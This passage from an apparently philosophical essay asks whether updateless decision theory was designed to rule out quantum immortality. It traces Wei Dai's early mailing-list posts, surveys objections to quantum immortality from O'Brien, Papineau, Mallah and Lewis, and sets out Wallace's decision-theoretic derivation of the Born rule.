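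Dai requires only that the predictor be more likely to predict payment if S does pay, by a large enough margin. If paying raises the chance of a favorable prediction by d, the average gain is 5,000d − 50, which is positive whenever d exceeds 0.01, so a predictor who is right 51% of the time is accurate enough.

Dai's second example shows that an agent that never updates can still act as if it learns from evidence. An urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, S sees the colors drawn so far and gives a probability that the next ball is red, earning a score that rewards accurate probabilities. If the first ball is red, S's response affects only the orders of drawing in which red comes first, and the second ball is red in four-ninths of those. The response with the best average score is therefore 4/9, which is also what an agent who updates would say. UDT departs from ordinary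 learning only where something outside the observed situation depends on the agent's response, as the tails run does in the mugging.

The 2009 post doesn't discuss quantum suicide. Its third and last example is a multiverse in which every mathematical structure exists, and S tries to improve whichever parts of mathematics depend on its decisions. The rule has no term for death, survival or consciousness. One commenter took it as an axiom that a decision algorithm should need no hacks for exceptional situations. All this is only mild evidence against the charge, since an inventor can pick a general rule for its effect on one case.

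### A believer's values in Dai's algorithm

We can test the charge more directly by giving the algorithm the values of someone who believes in quantum immortality. Suppose the agent in the pi experiment wakes up, and someone offers her a bet before she checks the digit. She wins $1 if her guess was right and loses $k if it was wrong. Under UDT, she decides whether to take the bet using the beliefs she held before going to sleep.

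She gave a probability of 0.1 to the digit being the one she guessed, in which case she wakes in every branch. She gave 0.9 to its being another digit, in which case she wakes only in branches with 1/128 of the weight. If she adds up her winnings by branch weight, the bet is worth

0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × (1/128) × k,

which is positive as long as k is below about $14.20. She will risk fourteen dollars to win one.

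Now suppose her utility for a world is her average winnings over only the branches where she is alive. The factor of 1/128 disappears, the bet is worth 0.1 − 0.9k, and she refuses to risk more than 11 cents. She therefore bets as if her guess were probably wrong and the coins were certain to save her. Miller and Turchin describe this reasoning as the counterargument from path-dependent identity. On this argument, her guess is wrong nine times out of ten but she survives anyway, so the low chance of seven heads doesn't matter.

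Both agents follow UDT exactly. If Dai had meant to block quantum immortality, UDT would be a poor way to do it, because a believer can restore the idea by changing her utility function. The skeptic's reply also holds, since each agent can put a definite price on the bet without asking what she would "really" experience.

### Dai's route to the theory

Dai's interest in these questions long predates UDT. In the comments on his *List of Problems That Motivated UDT*, he recalls writing in 1997, when he had no interest in AI, about how people would deal with probabilities once it became possible to copy minds. *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a message from that September titled "copying related probability question" and Dai's January 1998 announcement of a mailing list called "everything", where much of the later discussion took place.

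A forerunner of UDT appeared on that list in February 2001. Dai (2001), in *no need for anthropic reasoning*, started from the problem of the reference class, which is the group of observers from which a person is supposed to consider herself a random draw. Nobody knew how to choose the group. To avoid the problem, Dai imagined an oracle, a non-sentient machine that answers questions to serve some goal. The oracle locates all its instances, across all possible worlds, that are considering the same question. For each possible answer, it works out what would happen if they all gave it, and then it gives the best one. Dai suggested that people can do the same. Someone facing a bet on a coin knows that she has indistinguishable instances in both heads worlds and tails worlds, so she can consider what follows if all of them accept.

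That is a large part of UDT, eight years early, and it doesn't involve dying. The replies are even stronger evidence that Dai wasn't trying to block quantum immortality. Jacques Mallah, who later attacked quantum immortality in print, objected that any reasonable goal must depend on how much measure the various conscious thoughts have. Dai disagreed, writing that one can care about any property of the entire structure of computation, and that no goal is unreasonable unless it is ill-defined, self-defeating or contradictory. Someone trying to stop people from ignoring the branches where they are dead would have welcomed Mallah's restriction.

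He continued this line of thought the following year. In April, Dai (2002) asked in *decision theory papers* who else was interested in decision theory as it relates to the hypothesis that all universes exist. He also recommended the economist Barton Lipman's work on agents who don't know every logical consequence of their beliefs. In June, *self-sampling assumption is incorrect* (Dai, 2002) argued against the rule that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all observers.

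In Dai's argument, four copies of a person must each guess the millionth binary digit of pi. Two copies see the true digit and two see the wrong one, but none knows which he has seen. A copy who guesses wrong is halted at once. If all four guess the digit they were shown, one of the successful copies has a very pleasant experience, E1, and the other a slightly less pleasant one, E2. If all four guess the opposite digit, both successful copies have E1. A copy who considers himself a random one of the four compares ¼U(E1) + ¼U(E2) with ½U(E1) and must prefer the second strategy. Dai saw no reason why the person must prefer it, since he might value variety among his copies, just as someone who prefers televisions to stereos may still want one of each rather than two televisions.

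Hal Finney, a regular on the list, replied that experiences in separate copies cannot interact, so their values can only add up. Dai didn't accept this, though within two weeks he retracted his claim about the sampling rule, saying he had probably been using it incorrectly. His point about values remained in the 2009 algorithm, where utility applies to all the runs taken together, so the value of one run need not be independent of what happens in the others.

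### The list of ten problems

Dai published his list in June 2012, almost three years after the theory. It covers only the problems that helped motivate the first version. The charge rests mostly on this list, which includes quantum immortality, although a list made in hindsight is weaker evidence than the letters. The right-hand column below is a judgment about how close each problem is to quantum immortality.

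| Problem on the list | What it asks | Tied to quantum immortality? |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeping Beauty | How to judge a coin toss when one may have woken before | Closely |
| Indexical uncertainty | How to act when unsure who, where or when one is | Closely |
| All possible worlds exist | How to decide anything if every world is real | Closely |
| Quantum immortality and suicide | Whether to ignore branches without oneself | The item in dispute |
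| The nature of decisions | What a decision is, and which consequences count | In part |
| Wireheading, or Cartesianism | How an agent can care about the world and not just its sensory inputs | In part |
| Logical uncertainty | How to act on unproved mathematics | No |
| Hypercomputation | How to avoid assuming that the universe is computable | No |
| Newcomb's problem | Whether to take one box or two | No |
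| Prisoner's dilemma | Whether to cooperate | No |

A commenter objected that quantum immortality didn't belong there, arguing that the hard part of that puzzle is turning vague preferences into definite ones about branches. Once that is done, the commenter said, CDT and EDT reach the same decision as UDT, unless the case also involves some other problem that calls for UDT. The lottery calculations for quantum suicide support this, since the advice varied with the treatment of the dead branches and hardly at all with the decision theory.

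Dai answered by explaining how he had come to understand decisions. Before UDT, he had considered approaches in which quantum immortality was "sort of baked in". In one of them, nobody can change the quantum state of the world, and deciding means choosing which branch one's consciousness continues into. Anyone who thinks this way has already accepted quantum immortality, because they assume that consciousness always continues into some branch. UDT let Dai drop that assumption, since in UDT a choice affects how the world runs, not where the agent's consciousness goes.

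The charge that updateless decision theory was built to block quantum immortality is half right about the history. Quantum immortality was one of Dai's problems, and he was glad to be rid of it as a built-in assumption. But he only removed an assumption that guaranteed quantum immortality, and the believer's bet on pi shows that he didn't add one that rules it out.

Removing only this item from the case for UDT would be too lenient, because the problems marked "closely" raise much the same question about copies and branches, and a believer in quantum immortality could dispute Dai's handling of those as well. If we set those aside too, along with the two marked "in part", four problems remain. They support UDT less than one might hope. EDT and FDT also recommend cooperating with a twin, and although logical uncertainty may well have helped inspire UDT, Dai's 2009 post treats it as an open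 problem, with a placeholder where the solution should go.

None of those four supports the distinctive part of UDT, which is that it doesn't update. The main support for that is counterfactual mugging, which isn't on the list. Counterfactual mugging is the argument that best survives the charge, but Dai knew that some readers didn't find it a sufficient motivation. In September 2009, he offered them *torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher*, a post on anthropic reasoning.

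### From anthropic puzzles to ethical ones

In the same post, Dai remarks that UDT "converts anthropic reasoning problems into ethical problems". His example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Physicists have narrowed the candidates to two theories, T1 and T2, which are equally likely before considering that T2 implies a trillion times as many observers. A simple experiment could decide between them. A presumptuous philosopher tells the physicists not to bother, because anyone who finds herself existing should favor the theory with more observers.

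Dai then supposes that the experiment costs one dollar and that wrongly assuming T2 leads to a power plant explosion that kills someone. A UDT agent doesn't treat her own existence as evidence, so T1 and T2 stay at one-half each. However, her algorithm runs a trillion times as often if T2 is true, and each run that skips the experiment saves a dollar. Skipping it therefore saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills. The dispute is then about whether this tradeoff is ethical, rather than about the probability of T2. An agent who adds up benefits across people may skip the experiment, while one who averages them within each world will pay the dollar to run it.

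UDT converts quantum suicide in the same way, replacing "Should I expect to survive?" with "How much do I care about branches without me?", a question it doesn't itself answer. One participant complained that the theory "pushes the buck to unspecified 'preference'". Dai thought the conversion could still teach us something, because a firm opinion on one question has implications for the other. If the mother in Turchin's example cannot disregard the worlds where her child is left alone, she has a reason to reject the rule of counting only branches where she is alive, at least as a guide to action, and that reason doesn't depend on who invented UDT or why.

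Could UDT at least require some concern for branches one doesn't observe? SforSingularity, who had also written about Szegedy's game, told Dai that he didn't care about possible worlds other than the one he was in, so he might as well update. The reply was that anyone who expects to meet cases like counterfactual mugging would want her future self to care. But she may need to care very little. Suppose that on seeing heads, the agent values a dollar in the tails world at w times a dollar in her own. Paying $100 for Omega's $10,000 prize is worthwhile if 10,000w is more than 100, so a w just above 0.01 is enough. If the prize were $101, w would have to exceed 0.99. The agent is also alive to enjoy the money in the tails world, so she could pay Omega every time and still be indifferent to worlds in which she is dead.

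Finney had already objected, in December 2001, to treating such concern as a matter of taste. In the thread *relevance of the real measure* (2001), he imagined someone who bets on an unlikely outcome because she cares only about what happens if it occurs. He granted that this is rational in a certain sense, but said that it will lead to bad consequences in practice, because she will probably experience the other outcome. He concluded that agents can't set branch weights as they like. The argument works well for bets about money. It fails when the likelier outcome is instant death, because the agent will then not experience the bad consequences, as the believer in quantum immortality already holds.

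### Four reasons to be updateless

People who already have opinions about decision theory need a reason to become updateless, because on their current views, paying Omega after seeing heads is simply a loss. There are four such reasons, which differ in how much they depend on quantum immortality.

The most familiar reason is commitment. An agent who foresees cases like counterfactual mugging wants to be someone who would pay. She can't list all such cases in advance, so she resolves to act from now on as she would have wanted to commit herself to act. This reason, like counterfactual mugging, is independent of the paradox. But what people commit to depends on their values. The player in Jack's variant of Szegedy's game would refuse to pay beforehand to have the deaths cancelled, but would pay after hearing that he has lost. If he commits himself beforehand, he will refuse at both times, which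 makes him consistent but still a quantum gambler.

It also leaves gaps, because an agent can't usefully commit herself about a coin whose result she already knows, or about a case she is in from the start. This is a problem with mathematical coins, whose results an agent may be able to calculate. Suppose Omega uses a binary digit of pi. If the digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is 1, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on finding a 0. In the discussion of *torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher*, two participants disagreed about how much an updateless agent should refuse to learn. One argued that an agent able to calculate the digit should keep her money if it is 0. The other replied that Omega predicts what she would do on finding a 0, so an agent who would keep her money never gets the $10,000 when the digit is 1.

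An agent may instead pay because she cares directly about what happens in worlds she doesn't observe, perhaps because she thinks they exist. If she also cares about branches in which she is dead, she will decline the deadly lottery. Of the four reasons, this one bears most directly on quantum suicide. It is also the one that a believer in quantum immortality has no reason to grant, because the dispute is about whether to care about those branches.

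A more ingenious argument for paying appeals to the agent's uncertainty about her own position. If Omega predicts her choice by simulating her, she might be the simulation, and her payment would then earn the real person $10,000. If she values that person's money as her own and gives probability s to being the simulation, she should pay whenever 10,000s exceeds 100(1 − s), which is when s is above about 1%. This argument is hard to reconcile with the assumption that Omega is honest about the coin. It also requires a rule for dividing one's confidence among copies of oneself, the kind of rule Dai had hoped to avoid. It does not apply to quantum suicide, which involves no simulation.

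Finally, an agent may come to UDT by elimination. She rejects CDT over Newcomb's problem and EDT over some other case, and the remaining theories still involve updating. The most persuasive complaint against updating is that it forces her to assign probabilities to being a particular observer, which seems arbitrary and can expose her to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. Much of UDT's appeal comes from this complaint, although it belongs to the same family of problems as quantum immortality. The sure losses, however, don't depend on anyone dying or on any view about empty branches, since they arise in cases like Sleeping Beauty, where everyone wakes up and someone can verify the losses.

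## Objections to quantum immortality that need no decision theory

A decision theory leads an agent to refuse the quantum suicide lottery only if she already counts the branches where she is dead. Anyone who wants to dismiss quantum immortality therefore needs a reason from outside decision theory. Philosophers and physicists have looked for one in the rules of evidence, in theories of personal identity and in how people actually die. Dismissing quantum immortality on such grounds need not be circular, whatever led Dai to UDT.

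O'Brien's *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* separates two questions. The forward question is whether someone facing a quantum event that may kill her should expect to survive it. The backward question is whether surviving such an event gives her evidence for many worlds. Bayes' rule connects the two. If many worlds guaranteed that she would survive Tegmark's ten rounds, surviving them would multiply the odds in favor of many worlds by 1,024. If she were no more likely to survive under many worlds than in a single world, the odds wouldn't change.

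### Papineau and White on total evidence

Tegmark thought that surviving would raise the odds of many worlds, at least for the survivor. O'Brien reports that Papineau, who defended the many-worlds account of probability against Lewis's criticisms in *David Lewis and Schrödinger's Cat* (2004), argued that it would not. His argument relies on the rule that people should reason from everything they know. The survivor knows that somebody survived, which many worlds guarantees. But she also knows that *she* is the survivor, which is no more likely under many worlds than under its rivals. Papineau compares this to measuring the spin of a particle. If many worlds is true, some version of the experimenter is sure to see "up", yet nobody thinks that seeing "up" confirms many worlds, because nothing guaranteed that this experimenter would be the one to see it.

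The philosopher Roger White had used the same reasoning in 2000 about the apparent fine-tuning of physics. Almost any sizable change to the constants of physics, it seems, would leave a universe without life. Some authors explain this with a multiverse. If the constants vary across enough universes, some will permit life, and observers can only find themselves in those. White objected that our evidence is that *this* universe permits life, not just that some universe does. He argued that the existence of many other universes does not make this one any more likely to permit life.

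O'Brien thinks that the two arguments either both succeed or both fail, which is awkward for believers in many worlds. Many philosophers reject White's argument, and Papineau, Wallace and the physicist Sean Carroll have all indicated that they find multiverse explanations of fine-tuning viable. Believers in many worlds already accept a multiverse of some kind, so giving up such explanations would be a real loss for them.

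The cases differ because the player existed before the experiment and can treat her existence as background knowledge, whereas nobody existed before this universe's constants were set. O'Brien replies that this difference helps Papineau only if the player and the survivor are determinately the same individual, which is unclear under many worlds.

### Who one becomes after branching

Someone about to measure a spin has two successors, one who will see "up" and one who will see "down". She can't be strictly identical to both, since they would then be identical to each other, but they lead separate lives. O'Brien sets out three accounts of her relation to them, from the philosophers Derek Parfit, Theodore Sider and David Lewis. The table applies each account to an event that kills someone instantly in one of two branches.

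| Account | Which successor is she? | What "I survived" adds to "someone survived" | What she can be unsure of beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit | The question has no answer; what matters is that her psychology continues | Nothing | Nothing, if she knows the physics |
| Sider | She will be each of them, in a sense that doesn't make them one person | Nothing | Nothing, if she knows the physics |
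| Lewis | Just one, because there were two people all along | That she was the one bound to survive | Which of the two she is |

On Parfit's and Sider's accounts, the word "I", spoken after the event, can only refer to the survivor. "I am the survivor" is therefore as uninformative as "the survivor is the survivor", and Papineau's extra evidence disappears. O'Brien grants that the person who sees "up" in an ordinary measurement learns something, because "I" could have referred to another person, but instant death leaves no other person for it to refer to.

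On Lewis's account, the survivor learns who she was all along. O'Brien argues that this requires a fact about identity beyond all the physical and psychological facts, one that no observation could detect. Carroll denies outright that such facts exist, and Wallace suspects that nothing settles whether Lewis's account is correct.

Papineau's argument may need a more modest assumption than O'Brien suggests. Wilson (2017), in *The Quantum Doomsday Argument*, distinguishes two readings of many worlds. If worlds *overlap*, they share their early history and then split. If they *diverge*, they are separate from the beginning but match until the event. Wilson says the mathematics fits both. On the diverging reading, two matching people are distinct, like inhabitants of two exactly similar planets, and either can wonder which world she is in. Papineau's argument would then depend on a disputed reading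 of the physics, which is still an extra commitment but less mysterious than a hidden personal essence.

### Counting the survivors

Mallah rejects Tegmark's inference without settling questions of personal identity. He supposes that 200 people out of 10 billion play one round at even odds, so that about 100 survive. The chance that a given person finds herself among those survivors is about 100 in 10 billion, or one in a hundred million. This figure is the same whether we count people in a single world or add up branch weights in many worlds, so finding oneself among the survivors favors neither theory.

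Turchin answers that this depends on the length of the run. With 200 players, a survivor after eight rounds isn't surprising. After twenty rounds, a single world has only about a 1 in 4,096 chance of containing one (he rounds 200 up to 256; 200 gives about 1 in 5,243), so a survivor would suggest that reality is larger than it looks. Turchin's non-violent version is someone who lives to about 140, when the longest recorded life is 122 years. Half of centenarians die within about a year, so living from 100 to 140 is like surviving forty rounds.

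But the branches that contain a twenty-round survivor also have a total weight of about 1 in 5,243, so a bystander who meets such a person should be equally surprised on either theory. The evidence favors many worlds only if it is described as the existence of a survivor *somewhere*, and Papineau rejects that description. The dispute is the same for Turchin's longer runs.

Mallah concedes that if the only observer who ever existed survived many rounds, her survival would be evidence for many worlds, because a single world would probably have no one left to observe anything. He thinks fine-tuning resembles this case, because a single universe with the wrong constants would contain no observers, whereas a game with 200 players leaves billions of people alive whatever happens. Mallah can therefore accept a multiverse explanation of fine-tuning and still deny that the game's survivors learn anything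 about many worlds. O'Brien's claim that the two inferences must be accepted or rejected together is a good reply to Papineau, but it doesn't answer Mallah's argument from counting observers.

The count does need a sampling rule, which tells each person to reason as if she were a random draw from all observers. *Existence Is Not Evidence for Immortality*, a reply to the philosopher Michael Huemer, presents a related view using the example of a prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired at him. "I exist now" gives him no evidence of a plot to save him, since he could say the same if he had fainted beforehand and woken with amnesia. "Fifty marksmen fired at me and I am alive" does give him evidence, because most people in that position survived thanks to a plot. The evidence depends on how common his situation is among observers, not on any fact about his essence.

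Such rules have odd consequences of their own. On Mallah's count, whether the survivor has evidence for many worlds depends on the number of bystanders, even though they play no part in the experiment. Wilson worries that favoring theories with more observers, as the presumptuous philosopher does, would confirm many worlds automatically, before anyone had survived the experiment. None of this involves a decision theory, but a supporter of UDT can't easily use Mallah's count, because Dai developed UDT partly to avoid choosing a group of observers to sample from.

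### Whether to expect survival

David Lewis's lecture *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, published posthumously in 2004, is the best-known philosophical defense of answering "yes" to the forward question. According to the University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction*, Lewis gives the usual argument that there is no experience of being dead to expect.

Lewis had held this view since about 1960, when he read a story about a company that claimed to transmit travelers but really copied them and killed the originals. Provided the killing was painless, he didn't think the company had done anything very wicked. "One surviving branch is good enough," he wrote in a 2001 letter to another philosopher, Peter J. Lewis. "Who needs two?" This seems inconsistent with his own account of persons, on which one of the two people present before the split dies. He explained that the two share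 all their thoughts until they part, so the wish to survive belongs to both, and one survivor is enough to satisfy it. If worlds diverge rather than split, nothing is literally shared, and the doomed person has a wish of her own that goes unfulfilled.

*Expecting Immortality* (2007), a philosophy blog post, replies that a person can expect to have no further experiences, even though nobody can expect to experience being dead. If one of an agent's two successors sees the danger coming before she dies, the agent should partly expect to see it and then experience nothing more. The post is more tentative about a successor who dies before having any experience, since that branch contains nothing to anticipate.

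Mallah argues that the speed of death makes no difference. He first supposes that the losers take several minutes to die. During that time, one group of people is unharmed and another is dying, and something terrible has obviously happened. The survivors gain nothing when the second group dies. They are physically just as they would have been if the deaths had been instantaneous, so instantaneous deaths are no better. In both cases there is less conscious life than before.

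Like SforSingularity, Mallah blames the belief in quantum immortality on picturing a single path through the branches. He also offers a reductio. If the surviving branch alone contained as much consciousness as there was before the event, then a harmless measurement, which leaves a living person in both branches, would double the total, and people would multiply their consciousness every time they measured a spin.

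This argument needs no decision theory, only the assumption that the amount of consciousness follows branch weight. It refutes the idea that survivors inherit what the dead have lost. A more careful believer in quantum immortality, who never claimed this, can agree that the total amount of consciousness falls and still say that she will experience a lower-weight future as fully as any other.

In *Why you don't want to get in the box with Schrödinger's cat*, Papineau argues that such a believer applies the survivor's certainty too early. The survivor should be certain that she survived once the danger is past. Before the danger, her chance of survival from her position then is 50%, and her confidence should match that. Papineau is answering Peter J. Lewis, who he thinks makes the same mistake by rescaling the probabilities to 100% too soon. O'Brien objects that many worlds contains only branch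 weights, and that how those should guide expectations is what is in dispute.

Papineau replies that no one has a deeper justification for matching confidence to chances in a single world either, so a believer in many worlds who matches her confidence to branch weights is no worse off. If he is right, the believer in quantum immortality still needs a reason to drop that rule when death is involved.

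Papineau also admits an exception for versions of the theory in which branches exist only where there are minds to experience them. In those versions, there would be no branch in which everyone was dead. In the more usual versions, physical processes separate the branches whether or not anyone is watching.

### Deaths that take time

Tegmark, whom Mallah quotes, accepts the quantum suicide argument but rejects quantum immortality, because the thought experiment depends on an abrupt death and dying is usually a gradual loss of awareness. Mallah also rejects quantum immortality but disagrees with this reason, since a person's gradual loss of awareness in one branch does not affect the branches where she remains alert.

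Slow deaths raise a more serious difficulty, because they leave time in which a person doesn't know which branch she is in. Someone who may have received a fatal dose of radiation, but feels nothing yet, has living successors both in branches where the dose was fatal and in branches where it wasn't. She can wonder which kind she is in, and the usual probabilities apply. O'Brien calls this a powerful objection. He doubts that there is always a definite fact about whether the branching has already happened, but he restricts his case to deaths without such an interval. His example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and kill everyone before they could notice. Hardly any real dangers are like that. The objection therefore does the most damage to quantum immortality, which is supposed to cover every danger,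 and it depends on facts about dying rather than on a decision rule.

A believer can reply that however ill a person becomes, some branch always contains a version of her who lasts a little longer. David Lewis concluded that if the argument is sound, each of us should expect to live forever in a more and more damaged state. Papineau reports that Lewis took this as a reason to wish the theory false, but it is not a reason to believe that the theory is false or the argument unsound.

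Aranyosi (2012) argues in *Should we fear quantum torment?* that the relevant branching happens just before a person would lose consciousness, not just before she would die, because the argument depends on consciousness. She should then expect to avoid serious injury instead of repeatedly surviving it. He adds that severe brain damage reduces the capacity to suffer, and that patients who emerge from a coma remember little. At worst, she would in the long run have one very brief moment of dim awareness. Turchin replies that many lasting conditions cause distress without threatening consciousness. Aranyosi's argument therefore applies better to the accidents Lewis discussed than to chronic illness. *Why We Shouldn’t Pity Schrödinger’s Kitty* (2019) instead treats Lewis's worry as a problem about which later individual counts as the same person, drawing on Robert Nozick's theory that a person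 continues as her closest continuer.

Mallah also argues from his readers' ages. If people lived forever at undiminished weight, nearly all their moments would come after a normal lifespan, so finding oneself within a normal lifespan would be strong evidence against immortality. If an 80-year normal life were followed by a million more years, for instance, the chance of being in the first 80 would be about 1 in 12,500. But if the survivors' weight keeps shrinking, most conscious moments fall within a normal lifespan, and the evidence is consistent with endless survival at ever smaller weight. Mallah accepts this but denies that such survival should be called immortality.

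The argument also relies on weighting moments correctly. Wilson shows what happens if one counts branches equally instead. Branches multiply so fast that almost all versions of a person exist near the end of her life, however long it is. Ten two-way splits turn one branch into 1,024, and real branching is far faster. Finding herself alive now would therefore be overwhelming evidence that she is about to die. Wilson regards this conclusion as absurd and tries to avoid it, but it is a reason to distrust arguments that treat one's present moment as a random draw.

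### Where a theory of choice comes in

Papineau, Carroll and Wallace all hold that a person should treat death in some branches as she would treat an equal chance of death. Part of their case concerns belief, but much of it concerns what she should care about. Papineau contrasts two premises. On one, rational agents weigh the good and bad results their successors will experience. On the other, they weigh results in every branch, even those where they have no successor. He prefers the second because it gives the same advice as ordinary thinking. He also points out that if a future is valuable because it contains a person's experiences, one without them must be worth less. The advice is sensible, but both premises are rules for choosing, so anyone who rejects quantum immortality on this ground is relying on part of a decision theory.

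Carroll's argument, as O'Brien describes it, also begins with values. Many people find the prospect of oblivion upsetting in itself, and the branches where they die are as real as the rest. The survivor's good fortune doesn't make up for those deaths. Someone who loses a dollar on a 50-50 bet isn't consoled by another self who has won a million, since they are different people after the split. But the bet was still an excellent one to accept, so the example shows that the losers' losses are real without settling how much they should count beforehand.

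Mallah also appeals to values to explain why the loss of conscious life matters. He multiplies the amount of consciousness in each branch by its quality and adds up the results, and this total falls when people die. He admits that no such scheme is correct or incorrect. He relies instead on his impression, from many conversations, that believers in quantum suicide want more conscious life and haven't noticed that they would lose some.

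Wallace argues formally, from axioms about rational preference, that branch weights should guide choice, but he does not claim to have decisively refuted quantum immortality. O'Brien's point about which outcomes belong in the calculation also applies here. The question "What should I expect to happen?" has the usual answer in terms of weights, while "In which futures should I expect to find myself?" excludes futures in which the person asking no longer exists. O'Brien sees no conflict between the two answers and no fact about the world that makes one question the right one to care about.

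O'Brien tries to break the tie with a story. Humanity comes to depend on a new form of fusion power, and physicists later discover that the reactors, which have been running for over twenty years, should have triggered vacuum decay almost at once. Scientists conclude that many worlds is true and that nearly every branch has been destroyed. At first people are terrified, but nobody can stay terrified for decades, and most come to expect survival. He infers that expecting survival is the more livable attitude and better fits what people care about.

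He anticipates the complaint that they are merely getting used to danger, and replies that their adjustment reveals their preferences. He also concedes that almost all of their successors are dead and have no preferences. This seems to damage his argument more than he admits, because the only people left to consult are those for whom expecting survival has always worked. They are a biased sample, as lottery winners would be in a survey on whether to buy tickets.

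O'Brien holds that rejecting quantum immortality is tenable, but that it forces "austere" believers in many worlds, who want a universal quantum state and very little else, to take on commitments they would rather avoid. To reject the backward claim in Papineau's way, they must accept hidden facts about personal identity and give up multiverse explanations of fine-tuning. To call the forward claim mistaken, they must accept either those facts about identity or objective facts about which values are rational. Philosophers who already believe in such facts don't face this difficulty. An austere believer who accepts neither kind of fact can still decline to live by quantum immortality, but she must describe this as a preference, and she can't tell someone who prefers otherwise that he has made an error.

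## Deriving the Born rule from rational choice

A believer in many worlds who refuses the deadly lottery could defend her refusal as more than a preference if rationality alone required her to count every branch by its weight. The physicist David Deutsch published a proof of roughly this kind in 1999, and Wallace (2009), in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions*, rebuilt it from explicit axioms. Both wanted to explain why branch weights work like probabilities, not to address quantum suicide. Their critics say they assumed what they were trying to prove.

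### Why weight needs an argument

In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) use a jar of 100 marbles, 43 of them red, to explain the difficulty. The 43% becomes a probability only when somebody draws a marble by a process that is blind to color. The many-worlds interpretation has no such draw, because all the branches exist and nothing picks one out. Branch weights add up to one, but that doesn't make them probabilities, since the fractions of an object's mass in its various parts also add up to one.

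Vaidman responded by postulating that confidence in a branch should match its weight. Adlam and Barandes object that branches emerge from the quantum state and are not basic ingredients of the theory, so their properties ought to emerge from that state too, rather than be postulated separately. Similarly, a chemist who had derived the existence of tables and chairs couldn't then add a law that they are yellow.

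Deutsch asks how a rational agent would bet if she knew that every outcome happens. Wallace, like Papineau, thinks that nobody has justified the rule of matching confidence to known chances even in a single world. Someone who is 99% confident that an apparently fair coin will land heads breaks no axiom of standard decision theory. If the proof works, a believer in many worlds can derive her version of that rule, which gives her an advantage over believers in a single world.

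### The proof

The agent in the proof believes in many worlds and knows the quantum state of the system she is betting on. (*A decision-theoretic approach to dealing with uncertainty in quantum mechanics* (2025) develops a rival theory for agents who don't know the state.) Her "reward" in a branch covers everything she cares about there. Suppose that a particle will come out "up" in half the weight and "down" in the other half. Bet A pays $100 on up, and bet B pays $100 on down. Wallace argues that she must be indifferent between them:

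1. After either bet, each successor can erase the record of how the particle came out and keep only her money, or her lack of it.
2. The successors don't mind erasing the record, since it changes nothing they care about.
3. Because none of them minds, the original agent doesn't mind either. For her, each bet is as good as the same bet followed by erasure.
4. After erasure, A and B leave the world in the same physical state, with one paid branch and one unpaid branch of equal weight. She has no grounds for preferring a state to itself.
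5. So she is indifferent between A and B.

The fourth step depends on the equal weights. If up had weight 2/3, bet A would pay out in a branch of weight 2/3 and bet B in a branch of weight 1/3, and no erasure could make the two resulting states the same.

To deal with unequal weights, Wallace divides the larger branch. Bet C pays $100 on up, which has weight 2/3, and nothing on down, which has weight 1/3. Bet D uses a different particle with three possible results, each of weight 1/3, and pays $100 on two of them. After C, the successor with the money can measure something irrelevant that splits her branch into two branches of weight 1/3, each containing $100. She doesn't mind doing this, so neither does the original agent. There are now three branches of equal weight, and two of them contain $100, just as after D. Erasing the remaining differences makes the states identical, so C and D are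 equally good. A paid branch of weight 2/3 therefore counts as much as two paid branches of weight 1/3 each.

The rest of the argument is close to ordinary decision theory. Wallace shows that moving weight from a worse reward to a better one always improves a bet, and then uses bets to measure utility. Suppose $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a sure $50 and a bet that pays $100 with weight 0.6 and nothing otherwise, then $50 has a utility of 0.6. Now suppose a bet pays $100 with weight 0.2, $50 with weight 0.5 and nothing with weight 0.3. The successors who get $50 are indifferent between keeping it and taking the bet on $100. The original agent can therefore treat the full bet as one that pays $100 with weight 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. This is the bet's expected utility, with branch weights in place of probabilities.

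### The axioms

Some of Wallace's axioms concern which acts are available, and the rest concern what a rational agent prefers. The table leaves out branching indifference and diachronic consistency, the two axioms that have drawn most of the criticism.

| Axiom | In plain words |
|---|---|
| Reward availability | In any branch, the agent can receive any reward. |
| Branching availability | She can split her branch into parts with any weights she likes. |
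| Erasure | She can bring two branches with the same reward into the same physical state. |
| Problem continuity | If an act is available, so are acts that differ from it very slightly. |
| Ordering | She ranks the available acts consistently. |
| State supervenience | Her preferences depend only on the physical state in which the acts leave her branch. |
| Macrostate indifference | She doesn't care about microscopic detail. |
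| Solution continuity | If she prefers one act to another, very small changes to the two acts don't alter this. |

Under *branching indifference*, an agent is indifferent between doing nothing and an act that leaves all her successors with the reward she already has, however many new branches the act creates. Wallace argues that an agent who cared about the number of branches could never act on that preference. Branching happens all the time and nobody can control it, and there is no definite number of branches, because the number depends on how finely one chooses to distinguish them.

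*Diachronic consistency* is a branching version of dynamic consistency. Suppose an agent will perform one act and then either V or W. If her successor in every branch likes V at least as much as W, she must like the plan ending in V at least as much as the plan ending in W. If at least one of those successors also strictly prefers V, she must strictly prefer the plan ending in V. The formal axiom exempts "null" branches, where the agent doesn't care what happens.

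Wallace grants that people sometimes disagree with their later selves, as when someone asks a friend not to let her order a third glass of wine. But such conflicts are isolated, and people manage them while generally agreeing with their later selves. Since branching never stops, an agent who routinely disagreed with her successors couldn't carry out any plan.

### Do the branches already depend on the weights?

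The bets pay out in branches, so the proof requires that there be branches. Physicists explain branches by decoherence, a process in which a system's interactions with its surroundings almost entirely stop its components from interfering with one another, so that each evolves nearly as if it were alone. Some interference always remains, and Baker (2006), in *Measurement Outcomes and Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, asks what justifies ignoring it. The usual answer is that its weight is tiny, so it will hardly ever show up. But this assumes that weight is a guide to probability, which is what the proof is supposed to establish. The proof would then be circular, because it relies on branches that we could identify only by assuming the Born rule or something like it.

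Baker rejects the reply that two nearly identical quantum states must describe nearly identical worlds, because physicists regard such states as similar on the grounds that they yield similar statistics, and the statistics come from the weights. We can ignore branches of weight zero because they don't exist, but this reason doesn't extend to branches of small weight. Those do exist, and it makes no sense to say that an event in one of them approximately fails to happen.

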